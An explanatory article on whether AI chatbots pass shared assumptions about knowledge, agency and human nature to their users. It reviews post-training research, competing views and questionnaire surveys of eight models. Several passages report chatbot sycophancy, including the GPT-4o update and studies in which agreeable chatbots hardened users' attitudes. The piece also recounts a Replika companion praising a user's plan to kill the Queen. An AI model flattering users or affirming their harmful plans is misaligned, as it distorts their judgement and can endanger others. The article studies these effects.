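# How AI systems pass on assumptions about knowledge, agency and consciousness to their users

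## What it means for an AI system to pass on a worldview

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from large collections of text to predict how a text continues. People ask them about plain facts, but also about illness, work, faith and family. A useful answer to a question of the second kind must rest on some assumption about what a person is, how far people control their lives, or which sources deserve trust. A model's defaults are the views on these matters that its answers express or presuppose when nobody has asked it to take a particular point of view. Some researchers hold that widely used models have similar defaults and pass them on to their users. Others doubt that the defaults are stable, or that users adopt them.

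### What counts as a worldview

A worldview is a set of basic assumptions about what exists, what people can know, what they are like and what matters. The psychologist Mark Koltko-Rivera drew the idea together in a much-cited review of 2004. His definition, which Integral Leadership Review's *A Summary of "The Psychology of Worldviews"* reproduces, covers both what is and what ought to be. It allows that nobody may be able to prove a worldview's assumptions, although a person's other beliefs rest on them. Koltko-Rivera sorted the assumptions into seven groups, and within each group into dimensions, each with a few standard positions. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, turned the scheme into a survey of 42 questions for AI models. One question from each group gives an idea of the range:

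| Group | Example of a question | Standard positions |
|---|---|---|
| Human nature | Can human nature change? | Changeable, permanent |
| Will | Do people have free will? | Volition, determinism |
| Cognition | Which sources of knowledge are reliable? | Authority, tradition, the senses, reason, science, intuition, revelation and others |
| Truth | Do fundamental truths hold for everybody? | Universal, relative |
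| Behaviour | What decides how a life turns out? | Action, personality, luck, chance, fate, society, divinity |
| Relations between people | Who comes first when a person's interests conflict with the community's? | The individual, the group |
| World and life | Is there anything besides matter and energy? | Spiritualism, materialism |

Many of the positions are compatible. For example, a person can credit both effort and luck. Psychologists also study individual parts of a worldview. *Primal World Beliefs* (Clifton, Baker and colleagues, 2019) focuses on very general beliefs about the world itself, such as whether it is good, safe, enticing and alive.

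Few people could state their own answers to such questions. A doctoral thesis from Lund University, *The Psychology of Worldviews*, which shares its title with Koltko-Rivera's article, distinguishes a worldview that someone has worked out as a philosophy from one made up of presuppositions, many of them unconscious. The thesis treats presuppositions as the proper subject for psychology because everyone has them, while hardly anyone has a finished philosophy. It also describes them as central, since other beliefs get their meaning from them and a person can rarely give one up without changing many other beliefs. This is a reason to expect that a single conversation with a chatbot will seldom overturn a presupposition, though only measurement can show whether that is true.

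Facts, opinions, values and ontological assumptions are different things. The number of people over eighty who live alone is a fact, which a census can check. "The state should pay for home care" is a political opinion, a position on something that governments decide. "It is good to look after one's parents" is a value. An ontological assumption is about what kinds of things exist and what they are. People who accept the same fact, opinion and value can assume either that a human being is first a separate individual who then forms relationships with others, or that a human being is somebody's child and somebody's sister from the start.

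Worldviews are not sharply separate from values and political opinions. Koltko-Rivera counts values as one kind of belief within a worldview, and one of his dimensions is whether political and economic systems are just, which comes close to a political opinion. A workable way to distinguish worldview assumptions from opinions is that an assumption bears on many issues rather than a particular one. Two people who share an assumption may still vote differently.

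Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ontologies in Design* that research on bias in AI has concentrated on values and mostly missed ontological assumptions. In their leading example, recounted in Stanford HAI's *When AI Imagines a Tree* (2025), Haghighi asked ChatGPT to draw a tree and got a trunk with branches and no roots. When she added that she was from Iran, the picture gained Iranian patterns and a desert, but still no roots. Roots appeared only after she wrote that everything in the world is connected. An audit of how fairly a model represents different countries would detect the change of scenery but not the assumption that a tree ends at the ground. A few prompts to one system can't show how common such assumptions are, but they illustrate what a study of values can overlook.

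### One question, two replies

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that a firm in another city has offered her a job at a fifth more pay. The city is four hours away by train. Her parents are 79 and 82, and her father fell twice last winter. Her brother lives near them and works full time. A home-care service could call every morning. She asks whether she should move. One possible reply is this:

> It comes down to what you want from the next few years. The job pays a fifth more, and the city is four hours away by train, so you can decide how often to visit. Your parents are 79 and 82 and your father fell twice last winter, so you would have to consider how much worry you are prepared to carry. Your brother works full time but lives nearby, and a home-care service could call every morning. You care about your parents, and that counts, but this is your life and your decision.

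Another reply uses the same facts:

> The decision depends on what your family needs over the next few years and who can provide it. Your parents are 79 and 82, and your father fell twice last winter. Your brother lives nearby but works full time, and if you go, your share of the care falls to him. A home-care service could call every morning, which would help but wouldn't take a daughter's place. The city is four hours away by train. The job pays a fifth more, which may help all of you. You care about your parents, so it would make sense to talk to them and your brother before you answer the firm, because this is their decision too.

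The two replies are equally accurate. Both treat care for one's parents as good, and neither takes a political position or tells her whether to stay or go. But the reply that begins with what she wants presupposes that she chooses independently, with her parents' needs among the considerations she weighs. The reply that begins with her family presupposes that family duties already bind her, and it gives her parents and brother a say. In Koltko-Rivera's scheme, the replies differ on the individual's relation to the group and on whether people are at their best independent or connected. They convey these assumptions through framing, which here consists of emphasis, wording and order.

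It is hard to see what a neutral reply would look like. A chatbot could set out both pictures and ask the woman which one fits her, and many people would prefer that, but it would still treat the choice as hers. The fair complaint against a default is therefore usually that it repeats one assumption to millions of people who never asked for it and may not notice it, rather than that it contains an assumption at all.

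### Where a model's defaults come from

The earliest source is the training text. A base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant, has learned only to predict text. Given the woman's question, it continues in whatever way the preceding words make likely, so its reply may read like an advice column one time and a lecture from a stern aunt another. Ideas that are common in the training text come up more readily than rare ones, and including the rare ones is not enough to bring them out. Haghighi and colleagues found that the chatbots they questioned, all now several generations old, had material on other views of the human being but presented it only when asked.

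Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. This usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers. Preference training often follows, in which the model learns from comparisons or scores which answers to favour. Haghighi and colleagues point out that the people comparing answers typically see only a few. If every answer they see treats the woman as an independent chooser, they cannot favour one that treats her differently.

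Researchers can test how much the training material matters. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used three base models with seven to eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They built eleven training sets, in which the share of examples matching one group's answer rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. Among each trained model's answers that matched either group's majority, they calculated the share that matched that group's. A score of 0.5 means that the model's answers matched each group's majority equally often.

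When one group supplied most of the training answers, the models agreed with that group even more often than their training examples did. They also favored that group, though less strongly, on questions that the training had not covered. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, they still favored the majority group, but the exaggeration largely went away. Smaller models trained on the output of a model with this preference acquired it too, even though that output contained no explicit opinion questions.

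The order of training matters too. Liu and colleagues restored an even score in a Llama model with a party preference by running a second round of supervised fine-tuning on a balanced dataset. Direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training, left the model close to where it had started when they used the same data. This fits the conclusion of *Value Drifts* (2025) that supervised fine-tuning does most to set a model's values and that preference training on widely used data mainly reinforces them. Preference data with a deliberately strong contrast could override those values.

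Both works concern a model's output. The experiment by Liu and colleagues measured multiple-choice opinions, so it supports a claim about ontological assumptions only by analogy. The spread to new questions suggests that a model learns something broader than a list of answers, but it could be a rule as shallow as "answer like a Democrat". One comparison by Lopez-Sola and colleagues is closer to the subject. In it, a Llama model described the world as less good, safe and alive after post-training than before.

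Developers also write instructions. In Constitutional AI, the developer writes a list of principles, the model criticises and revises its own drafts according to them, and the developer trains it on the revisions. Such principles usually name values such as harmlessness and transparency, and Haghighi and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how to use them to widen a model's ontological assumptions. The developer or the company running a chatbot can also place a shorter instruction, the system prompt, before the conversation. The models that Lopez-Sola and colleagues surveyed moved towards favouring hierarchical authority when a single sentence in the system prompt told them they were tax accountants.

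The conversation also shapes the assumptions in a model's replies. If the woman had asked how to stop feeling guilty about living her own life, her question would already have assumed an independent chooser. Models tend to agree with users and repeat their views back to them, which is called sycophancy. Long exchanges can shift answers further. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that survey answers changed more after 60-message dialogues between two copies of the same model than after one-sentence prompts. The answers a user gets after an hour may therefore differ from the default answers a researcher measured in a session with no earlier messages.

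### In what sense a model believes something

Lopez-Sola and colleagues answer the objection that a program assumes nothing by defining belief functionally. On their definition, a model has a belief insofar as treating it as having that belief helps explain and predict what it does. They leave open whether these are beliefs in the full human sense. The philosopher David Chalmers's term "quasi-beliefs" would also fit, since it covers states that explain some of what beliefs explain, whether or not they are real beliefs.

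Suppose a model answers hundreds of questions about careers, divorce and illness, and consistently treats relatives as factors for one person to weigh when deciding. An observer who assumes the model believes people are independent choosers will then predict its next reply better than one who doesn't. Under the definition, that is enough to attribute the belief to the model, but it doesn't show that the model has awareness or conviction. If slightly rewording the questions destroys the pattern, the attribution fails because it no longer predicts the model's replies.

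Lopez-Sola and colleagues propose that a worldview lies deeper than a persona, the character that a model plays. They imagine two equally helpful assistants, one that assumes human nature is good and one that assumes it is selfish. When a user asks whether to give another chance to someone who treated them unfairly, the first encourages forgiveness and the second advises caution. The example is plausible but hypothetical. They also acknowledge that a model's survey answers may not reflect anything inside it that guides its behaviour elsewhere.

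The functional definition is also limited when models are compared with people, because it covers only beliefs. The thesis *The Psychology of Worldviews* criticises Koltko-Rivera for building worldviews out of beliefs alone and neglecting concepts and emotional attitudes. A daughter who thinks of herself as bound to her family, for example, normally also feels bound. Under the functional definition, a user who adopts a model's assumption adopts only the belief, and would have to supply the feeling herself.

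### The three links in the claim

For a model to pass on a worldview, three things have to be true:

1. The model has a recurring assumption, one that comes back across topics, wordings and sessions.
2. The assumption shows in the answers that users receive.
3. Users come to hold the assumption because of those answers.

Each link needs its own evidence. A survey can show that a model repeatedly picks the same position from a list, but advising a worried daughter is a different task. All eight models that Lopez-Sola and colleagues surveyed described people as interdependent, yet any of them might still write the reply that begins with what she wants. An assumption in one answer also may not recur in others, since it may have come from the user's own words.

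The hardest step to establish is the effect on users. The woman may have thought of herself as an independent chooser for thirty years, in which case the reply changed nothing. She may notice the slant and dislike it. Or she may change her mind because she hadn't known about the home-care service, in which case a fact persuaded her, not the framing. Separating the effects of facts and framing requires specially designed studies, because real replies seldom match in their facts as closely as the two above.

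To show that an AI's answers change people's views, researchers run randomised experiments, assigning participants by chance to one reply or another so that the groups are alike on average beforehand. Small differences still arise by chance, but a gap too large for chance to explain must come from the replies. Researchers often measure the gap with Cohen's d, the difference between the two group averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. If agreement with a statement averages 54 points in one group and 50 in the other, with a standard deviation of 20, then d is 0.2, which they conventionally call small. If scores follow a bell curve, about 58 per cent of the higher group would then score above the other group's average, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

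The questions participants answer at the end matter as much as the random assignment. The woman's answer on whether the state should fund home care is an opinion. Researchers get nearer to an assumption about what people are if they ask her whether a family's needs come before a person's own plans, both in home care and in quite different matters. Most experiments with users so far have measured opinions on social and political issues.

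## Four views of what chatbots pass on

Researchers disagree about all three links in the claim. Their positions fall into four groups, though many researchers accept parts of more than one. They have argued for these positions more than they have tested them.

### Models spread one set of assumptions

The psychologist Celeste Kidd and the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane published an early version of this case, about false information and stereotypes, in *Science* in 2023. Trinity College Dublin's *Generative AI models are encoding biases and negative stereotypes in their users* presents their article to a general audience. They argued that, from early childhood, people form stronger beliefs when a speaker seems confident and well informed. Human speakers show doubt by hesitating or saying "I think", whereas the chatbots of the time produced fluent, confident text whether or not it was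 true. People also tend to consult a chatbot when they are unsure, which is when they are easiest to influence. Once they have an answer, their curiosity drops and they give later evidence less weight. Repetition then strengthens the belief. If all this is right, correcting a model does not help people who have already learned from it. Kidd and Birhane considered children especially vulnerable because they are quicker to treat technology as human and easier to influence.

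The experiments behind this reasoning mostly predate modern chatbots and involved human teachers or repeated statements. Kidd and Birhane therefore had good reasons to expect an effect on users but no measurements of it, and they called for studies that would provide them.

The argument is in one respect stronger for assumptions than for false statements. If a chatbot claims that a third of people over eighty fall every year, the daughter with the job offer can look it up. The reply that begins with what she wants assumes that she is an independent chooser without stating it, so she has no claim to look up. The philosopher David Lewis described the general pattern in 1979. When a remark makes sense only if something else is true, listeners usually accept it for the purposes of the conversation unless they have a reason to object. For example, if a colleague says he has to collect his sister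 from the station, people accept that he has a sister without asking for proof.

The argument becomes weaker in two other ways. A person can leave an assumption unchallenged during a conversation without believing it. And the daughter is unsure about the job, not about what a person is, so the openness that Kidd and Birhane describe may not extend to the assumption.

The rest of the case depends on scale. Before chatbots, she might have asked an aunt, a priest and a colleague, and heard three different ideas of what a daughter is. Now hundreds of millions of people ask the same handful of models. Those models can give alternatives, but Haghighi and colleagues found that they tend to do so only on request, and someone who hasn't noticed an assumption has no reason to ask for another. In *Playing with the dials of belief*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) add that many conversations with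 similar defaults might shift what a whole population treats as normal, even if each person's views change only a little.

Later versions of the view cover what users do as well as what models produce. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) describe people who let an AI system form and maintain their beliefs for them. They expect this to affect how people act and how their beliefs fit together. A person who does this no longer has a separate way to notice a slant in the system's answers.

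The philosopher Susan Schneider, writing in Nautilus, predicts "intellectual leveling". In her account, a chatbot infers a user's personality from past conversations and adapts its tone and content to it. Users with similar personalities and histories who ask similar questions then reach similar conclusions, and each may feel they discovered the conclusion themselves. When some of them post it online, it enters the training data of later models, and the range of ideas narrows further.

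Schneider's evidence is the transcripts that worried users email her, many of them about whether chatbots are conscious. She acknowledges that this collection could mislead her, since people who have unremarkable conversations don't email her about them. Her view also differs from the simpler claim that all users pick up the same assumptions. If chatbots adapt to personality, they could produce several basins, where users within each group would agree with one another while the groups grew further apart.

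### Models have no stable worldview to pass on

The best-known argument for this view comes from Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They describe a chatbot as a character, and the underlying model as able to continue the conversation as any of a great many characters. They illustrate this with the game of Twenty Questions. A human player thinks of an object at the start and sticks to it, but a chatbot can answer the questions without having settled on one. When the other player gives up, the model names an object that fits the answers so far, and if it generates that reply again, it may name a different object that also fits.

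An apparent conviction could arise in the same way. The daughter reads a reply that treats her as someone who chooses independently, and she supposes that the chatbot sees people that way. If she had asked for a new reply, she might have read the one that begins with her family. Grgur Kovač and colleagues (2023) describe a language model as a superposition of cultural perspectives, meaning that it contains many of them and the context determines which one appears.

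Such variety is to be expected, because the training text includes Catholic sermons, self-help books, Confucian commentaries and arguments between strangers. A question about ageing parents resembles different parts of that text when asked in Turkish than when asked in English. Roles matter too, as the accountants in the survey by Lopez-Sola and colleagues showed. Morrin and colleagues cite evidence that a model's persona shifts as a conversation grows longer and the model has more remembered material to draw on. They also cite research in which personality-like features of the output changed with the sampling settings, which control how often the model picks a less likely next word.

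Models also change between releases. In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that a routine update had inadvertently made GPT-4o much more sycophantic. Researchers who had measured its defaults a month earlier would have tested a somewhat different product. A default can therefore stay consistent through a week of testing and still not last long enough to shape a generation of users.

People who believe in shared defaults can accept nearly all of this. A model's ability to produce many perspectives is weak evidence about which one it produces when nobody asks for a particular one, and most people who want job advice do not first assign the chatbot a role. Post-training also deliberately narrows the range so that one character, the helpful assistant, appears reliably. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a trained preference spread to questions outside the training set, which suggests that this character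 can have leanings of its own. The important question for users is how much the answers vary with ordinary differences in how people word their requests.

Even if a model's answers are unstable, a user who happens to get an individualist reply could still adopt its assumption, while another user adopts the opposite one from the same model. Unstable answers would rule out a common direction of influence across users, which is the part of the claim that makes people worry about scale.

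### People learn facts and weigh arguments

Suppose a chatbot tells the daughter that balance exercises reduce falls in older people. She arranges a class for her father and takes the job. She changed her decision because she learned something true and relevant, which she could also have learned from a doctor or a leaflet. On this view, chatbots mostly influence people in this ordinary way, and calling that the transmission of a worldview makes learning sound involuntary and harmful.

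The background is research on how hard people are to fool. Dan Sperber and colleagues coined the term "epistemic vigilance" for the checks people run on what others tell them: whether the source is competent and honest, and whether the claim fits what they already believe. Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that these checks work rather well, and that mass persuasion mostly fails when it goes against what people already think. Alexander Coppock, in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), reports survey experiments in which people on opposite political sides read the same information and moved in the same direction, usually by small and similar amounts, but remained on opposite sides. All three works are on the reading list for Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, an interview with a philosopher who studies the subject. None of them is about chatbots, but dialogues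 in which models present evidence against conspiracy theories have produced lasting changes of mind, and their defenders also interpret these changes as a response to facts.

Deep assumptions should resist most of all. One way to see why is to treat belief change as a weighted average, which is how Morrin and colleagues think of it. They call the weight that a person gives to a belief or a source its precision. A person's new position is then

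new position = (own weight × own position + source's weight × source's position) ÷ (own weight + source's weight).

A scale from 0 to 100 can represent how much say a family has in one person's decisions. The daughter's view is at 40, and a chatbot's reply presupposes 80. If she gives her own view nine times the weight of the reply, she moves to (9 × 40 + 1 × 80) ÷ 10 = 44. If she gives them equal weight, she moves to 60. An opinion she formed last week about a tax proposal might have little weight, so a good argument could move it a long way. Her idea of what a person is supports many of her other beliefs, so its weight should be large and a few paragraphs should hardly move it.

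The argument can be challenged on how people count repeated replies. If the daughter reads ten replies with the same presupposition and counts each as new evidence, the same arithmetic gives her (9 × 40 + 10 × 80) ÷ 19, or about 61. That would be a mistake, because ten replies from one model are closer to one piece of evidence repeated than to ten separate pieces. Whether people make this mistake with chatbots is an empirical question, and it matters more for assumptions than for facts, because a fact usually needs to be stated only once.

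Some findings also count against the idea that users respond to reasons. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, had participants discuss moral dilemmas with a model that gave good reasons, no reasons or absurd reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons persuaded people no more than no reasons, although absurd reasons may have made the recommendation less persuasive. So people were somewhat vigilant, but they seemed to be screening out nonsense more than weighing arguments. Morrin and colleagues cite another study in which longer answers made users more confident even though the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. Both findings concern users' judgements of particular answers rather than their worldviews, but they show that something besides information affects how people respond.

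A more basic difficulty is that a person or process has to select the facts. The two replies about the job used identical facts so that only the framing differed. In practice, a reply that treats the daughter as an independent chooser is likely to mention salaries, career prospects and train times, while one that starts from the family is likely to mention her brother's working hours. She could read only true statements, respond reasonably to each, and still end up with the assumption that guided the selection. People who hold the learning view would call this an information effect, and strictly speaking they would be right, but the choice of facts would still have passed on an assumption.

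### Chatbots return what users bring

A man who believes that everything happens for a reason loses his job and asks a chatbot what the loss was meant to teach him. The chatbot lists several lessons, and he ends the conversation more convinced than before. The belief was already in his question, but someone who read only the replies might conclude that the chatbot leads people to believe in fate.

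Sycophancy makes such exchanges common. During preference training, human raters often reward agreeable answers even when they are less accurate, so the model learns to agree. In long conversations a model also mirrors the user's vocabulary and framing, and according to work that Morrin and colleagues summarise, it can adopt the user's way of interpreting events. Sycophancy is therefore a serious alternative to the idea of shared defaults, because if users held the same views their chatbots express, those views could have come from the users.

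Morrin and colleagues also describe experiments by Rathje and others in which short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and increased their certainty. Conversations with a disagreeable chatbot tended to lower certainty and sometimes made attitudes less extreme. Participants tended to see the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, despite their one-sided selection of facts, and preferred to keep talking to them. Although these effects are on users' opinions, they show that a chatbot can change people without moving them towards any position of its own.

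#### The priming experiment

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023) tested whether a user's expectations about a chatbot affect the conversation. They asked 310 people to talk to a mental-health chatbot for up to half an hour and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, they told each participant, at random, that the chatbot had no motives, that it cared about the user's well-being, or that it would try to manipulate them. The description did not change the chatbot itself. For 160 participants it ran on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and for the other 150 it was a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

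MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88 per cent of people told that the chatbot was caring believed it, as did 79 per cent of those told that it had no motives, but only 44 per cent of those told that it was manipulative. The descriptions also affected ratings of trustworthiness. On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-3 users gave the chatbot an average of 5.13 if they expected it to care, 4.59 if they expected no motives and 3.81 if they expected manipulation, according to the data that Pataranutaporn and colleagues published with the article. The highest and lowest of these averages differ by a Cohen's d of about 0.8, which is conventionally large. ELIZA's averages were all between 1.8 and 2.1, and chance could explain the differences. Expectations may have mattered less with a cruder program, but ratings so close to the bottom of the scale also had little room to fall.

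Because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, these results are good evidence that the descriptions changed users' opinions of the chatbot. The evidence that the descriptions changed the chatbot's replies is weaker. In Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot Influence What*, Pataranutaporn called AI "a mirror" and described the process as a feedback loop, in which users who think the AI is caring become more positive towards it, which makes it more positive too.

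To study this, the researchers used two programs that score how positive the words in a message are, and tracked the scores through each conversation. They grouped people by the motive they saw in the chatbot afterwards, rather than by the description they had heard. Among GPT-3 users who saw it as manipulative, the messages on both sides grew more negative. But the users may have come to see it that way because its replies had become more negative. Among users who saw the chatbot as caring, its messages grew slightly more positive, though the change was statistically significant with only one of the two programs. The users' own messages showed no reliable trend, which doesn't fit well with the idea that their warmth drove a feedback loop. Even in the conversations that grew more negative, a message's place in the conversation accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variation in tone.

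The experiment is therefore solid evidence that expectations shape a user's opinion of a chatbot, but only suggestive evidence that chatbots reflect those expectations back to the user. It measured tone and participants' opinions of the chatbot, but not their views on anything else.

#### Osler on hallucinating with AI

The philosopher Lucy Osler thinks a chatbot can do more than reflect. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) starts from distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can take place across a person and the things they use. The standard example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes the address of a museum in a notebook. He relies on the notebook as other people rely on memory, so the theory counts it as part of his remembering. Osler thinks the degree to which a tool is part of someone's thinking depends on factors such as how often they use it, how much they trust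 it and how closely it fits them.

Osler then gives Otto a chatbot with a record of their earlier conversations. If the chatbot includes an invented museum among his favourite places, he will look for a place he "remembers" but has never visited. People usually call the chatbot's error a hallucination. Osler applies the word to the whole faulty process of remembering, which now takes place across Otto and the chatbot, so in this sense he hallucinates with the AI.

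She is mainly interested in false beliefs that begin with the user. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told Sarai, his companion on the chatbot service Replika, that he was an assassin and planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Sarai replied that it was impressed, called the plan wise and told him it still loved him. On Christmas Day police arrested him in the grounds of Windsor Castle, where he was carrying a loaded crossbow. Clinicians judged that he had psychosis, and a court later sentenced him for treason.

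Osler argues that Sarai was a tool that Chail used to store and develop his plans, as he might have used a diary, but that it also seemed to be another person. People rely on others to confirm what is real. Someone who hears a faint ringing, for example, asks whoever is in the room whether they hear it too. Unlike a diary, a chatbot can appear to offer that confirmation, even to users who know it is not a person. But it has little access to a user's life beyond what the user writes. When Osler asks how to recover an inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault, Claude accepts the story and suggests talking to her mother, researching Swiss law and consulting a lawyer. Similarly, if someone describes only their own side of a break-up, a chatbot will probably treat them as the injured party.

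Osler thinks better fact-checking would not solve this, because facts about a user's family are rarely on record and many disputed points are matters of interpretation. Companies also have reasons to keep chatbots agreeable. In Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows*, she points to the complaints that followed the release of a less sycophantic ChatGPT in August 2025, after which OpenAI promised to make it warmer.

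Osler's argument is philosophical, and nobody knows what Chail would have done without the chatbot, so his case can't show how much it contributed. She acknowledges that it is speculative to say Sarai's approval helped turn a delusion into an act. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that people with psychosis have always worked the technology and media of their day into their delusions, but agrees that a partner that answers back is new. There is still little clinical research. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on "AI psychosis", of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots with simulated users.

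Osler's most useful idea for the wider question about worldviews is that a belief can develop between a user and a chatbot without either supplying all of it. Chail introduced the idea that he was an assassin, and Sarai assured him that his plan was sound. Asking which of them passed the belief on to the other would overlook how both contributed to it.

#### Hypotheses about the dials

Morrin and colleagues, most of whom work in psychiatry, try to explain why a chatbot's statements might carry too much weight. They treat the statements as testimony, which users weigh against what they already believe, and suggest that the design of the chatbot changes the weight. Their "dials" are features that a company can adjust, sometimes directly and sometimes through further training. The effects in the right-hand column are hypotheses:

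| Dial | What it changes | Effect that Morrin and colleagues expect |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | How much of earlier conversations the model can use | Recurring themes seem more reliable, and a personal story becomes easier to believe |
| Persona | Warmth, hedging, readiness to affirm or question | Warmth adds weight to what the chatbot says, while measured disagreement restrains conviction |
| Personalisation | How closely replies fit the user's preferences and phrasing | The user feels understood and considers fewer alternatives |
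| Pacing | How fast replies arrive | Fast replies prolong sessions, while slow ones leave time to consult someone else |
| Variability | How predictable the text is | Predictable text consolidates beliefs, while moderate variety can feel like a revelation |

They compare the dials to drugs that change how strongly people respond to evidence, though they intend this as an analogy rather than a claim about the brain. The result could range from "epistemic drift", a slow change in what seems plausible, to a fixed delusion. They expect people who are isolated, short of sleep or taking stimulants, for example, to be more susceptible. They also warn that heavy chatbot use may be a symptom of a developing delusion rather than its cause, and that in most cases it is probably one factor among several.

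Researchers could test the hypotheses by randomly assigning people to versions of a chatbot that differ in one respect. For instance, Morrin and colleagues predict that users of a chatbot with a longer memory will become convinced faster and consult fewer sources that contradict them. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) offers a related hypothesis, an "amplification spiral" in which mirrored language, personalised content and sycophancy reinforce each other.

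Two facts complicate the view that a chatbot mirrors its user. First, models sometimes develop themes that nobody introduced. Anthropic reported that when two copies of Claude 4 talked freely to each other, 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations turned to spiritual or meditative language within about thirty turns. Conversations with people may go differently, but the example shows that a model can have tendencies of its own. Second, sycophancy is itself a default. OpenAI's update made GPT-4o more flattering to all its users at once. A chatbot that confirms whatever people believe might still teach them all the same assumption about knowledge, that their own impressions are a good guide to the truth.

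### Where the views part

**Whether defaults are stable and shared.** Only the view that models spread one set of assumptions requires their defaults to be both stable and shared. Its supporters have to show that the same assumption appears across topics, wordings and languages, and in models from different companies. The role-play view predicts that assumptions will not stay consistent across these changes. The mirror view predicts, more specifically, that answers will vary with what users reveal about themselves.

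**Whether users adopt them.** Shared defaults and sycophancy lead to opposite predictions, at least in their simple forms. Suppose two sisters are at 30 and 70 on the scale for a family's say in a person's decisions, and a model's default is 60. If each sister moves a tenth of the way towards the default, they end up slightly closer together, at 33 and 69. If the chatbot agrees with each of them instead, they may move apart, to 25 and 75. An experiment that reports only the average change could miss both effects, because the average rises from 50 to only 51 in the first case and stays at 50 in the second. Researchers therefore need to know where each person began. To test for Schneider's basins, they would also need to look within groups of similar users, since people could converge within a group while the groups moved apart.

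People who think users simply learn from chatbots can accept that a chatbot changes someone's mind a great deal, as long as the facts and arguments it gives account for the change. This view could be tested by giving users the same facts and arguments and varying only the framing. If users' beliefs still differed with the framing, that would count against the view. If they didn't, people would still disagree about the selection of facts, which supporters of the view count as information and critics count as a way of passing on an assumption.

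**Whether it lasts.** Sperber's and Mercier's work suggests that people will retain a useful fact, but that their older beliefs will soon displace a presupposition they didn't notice. Changes that depend on constant affirmation might fade when the conversations stop. Morrin and colleagues mention that a break from the chatbot may weaken some patients' convictions, while in other cases the delusion persists. But people who use a chatbot every day do not take such breaks. An effect that fades within a week could last for years if each new conversation renews it, so a follow-up survey of people who saw one reply in an experiment would not show how long the effect lasts in regular users.

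## Whether models share stable assumptions

Researchers have looked for shared assumptions mainly by giving models questionnaires written for people. These studies measure what models output, but not what users take from it. Most of the questionnaires cover values and moral opinions. Lopez-Sola and colleagues came closest to measuring a worldview, because both of their questionnaires cover people and the world in general.

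### Two questionnaires and eight models

Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave questionnaires to eight models from six companies, treating each model as psychologists treat a participant. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, and one model each from Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each model took each questionnaire ten times, answering every question separately, without a system prompt or memory of earlier answers.

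The shorter questionnaire measures primal world beliefs with 18 statements, such as "Most things in life are kind of boring". Each has six answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, which convert to scores from 0 to 5. The researchers compared the models with 5,171 people who had taken the same test.

| Scale | Meaning of a high score | Human average (standard deviation) | Models that stood out |
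|---|---|---|---|
| Good | The world is good overall | 3.35 (0.73) | Claude Opus 5 close to the human average, GPT-4.1 nano lowest |
| Safe | The world is cooperative and mostly harmless | 2.88 (0.91) | Claude Opus 5 close to the human average, GPT-4.1 nano lowest |
| Enticing | The world is abundant and worth exploring | 3.83 (0.77) | Both Claude models close to the human average, Grok 4.3 lowest |
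| Alive | Events have a purpose or intention behind them | 3.01 (1.15) | Qwen3 235B highest, DeepSeek V4 Flash lowest |

As a group, the models scored below the human average on all four scales. The gap was widest for Alive and narrowest for Enticing. The models also differed from one another less than people do.

The result for Alive is hard to interpret because two of its five statements are about the respondent: that events seem to happen in order to help me, and that the universe needs me for something important. A chatbot that has learned to describe itself as a program may reject both, regardless of how it would answer questions about purpose in the world. The human averages are also limited because they come from volunteers, mostly American and English-speaking, and people in Lagos or Jakarta might have scored differently. The comparison therefore shows that the models gave a bleaker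 picture of the world than these volunteers did, but not that their picture is bleaker than that of people in general.

The longer questionnaire's 42 questions, based on Koltko-Rivera's scheme, offer 119 positions in total. For 53 of these positions, either all eight models chose the position in every run or none ever did. The models attributed human behaviour to both biology and environment, and to both reason and unconscious drives. They described people as equal and interdependent, and political and economic systems as unjust. They chose cooperation over competition and harmony with nature over mastery of it. They also described life as worthwhile on balance, which is in some tension with their low scores for how good the world is.

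Agreement on nearly half of the positions is less impressive than it sounds. When every model picks the same one of two options, their rejection of the other counts as a second shared position. Some options would also attract few people. For instance, the alternatives to saying that all human groups are equal in worth were that some are inherently superior and that most fall short. The questionnaire has no human norms, so nobody knows whether eight people picked at random would have agreed less.

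The models split most over five matters:

- whether morality has a source beyond human beings
- whether the community comes before the individual
- whether tradition is a reliable source of knowledge
- whether causal mechanisms give the best explanations
- whether prayer, ritual or magic can change the world.

All eight models called mutual reliance the ideal relationship between people. When interests conflict, however, six sided with the individual, and only the two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, put the community first. The two replies to the daughter with the job offer differ on a similar point.

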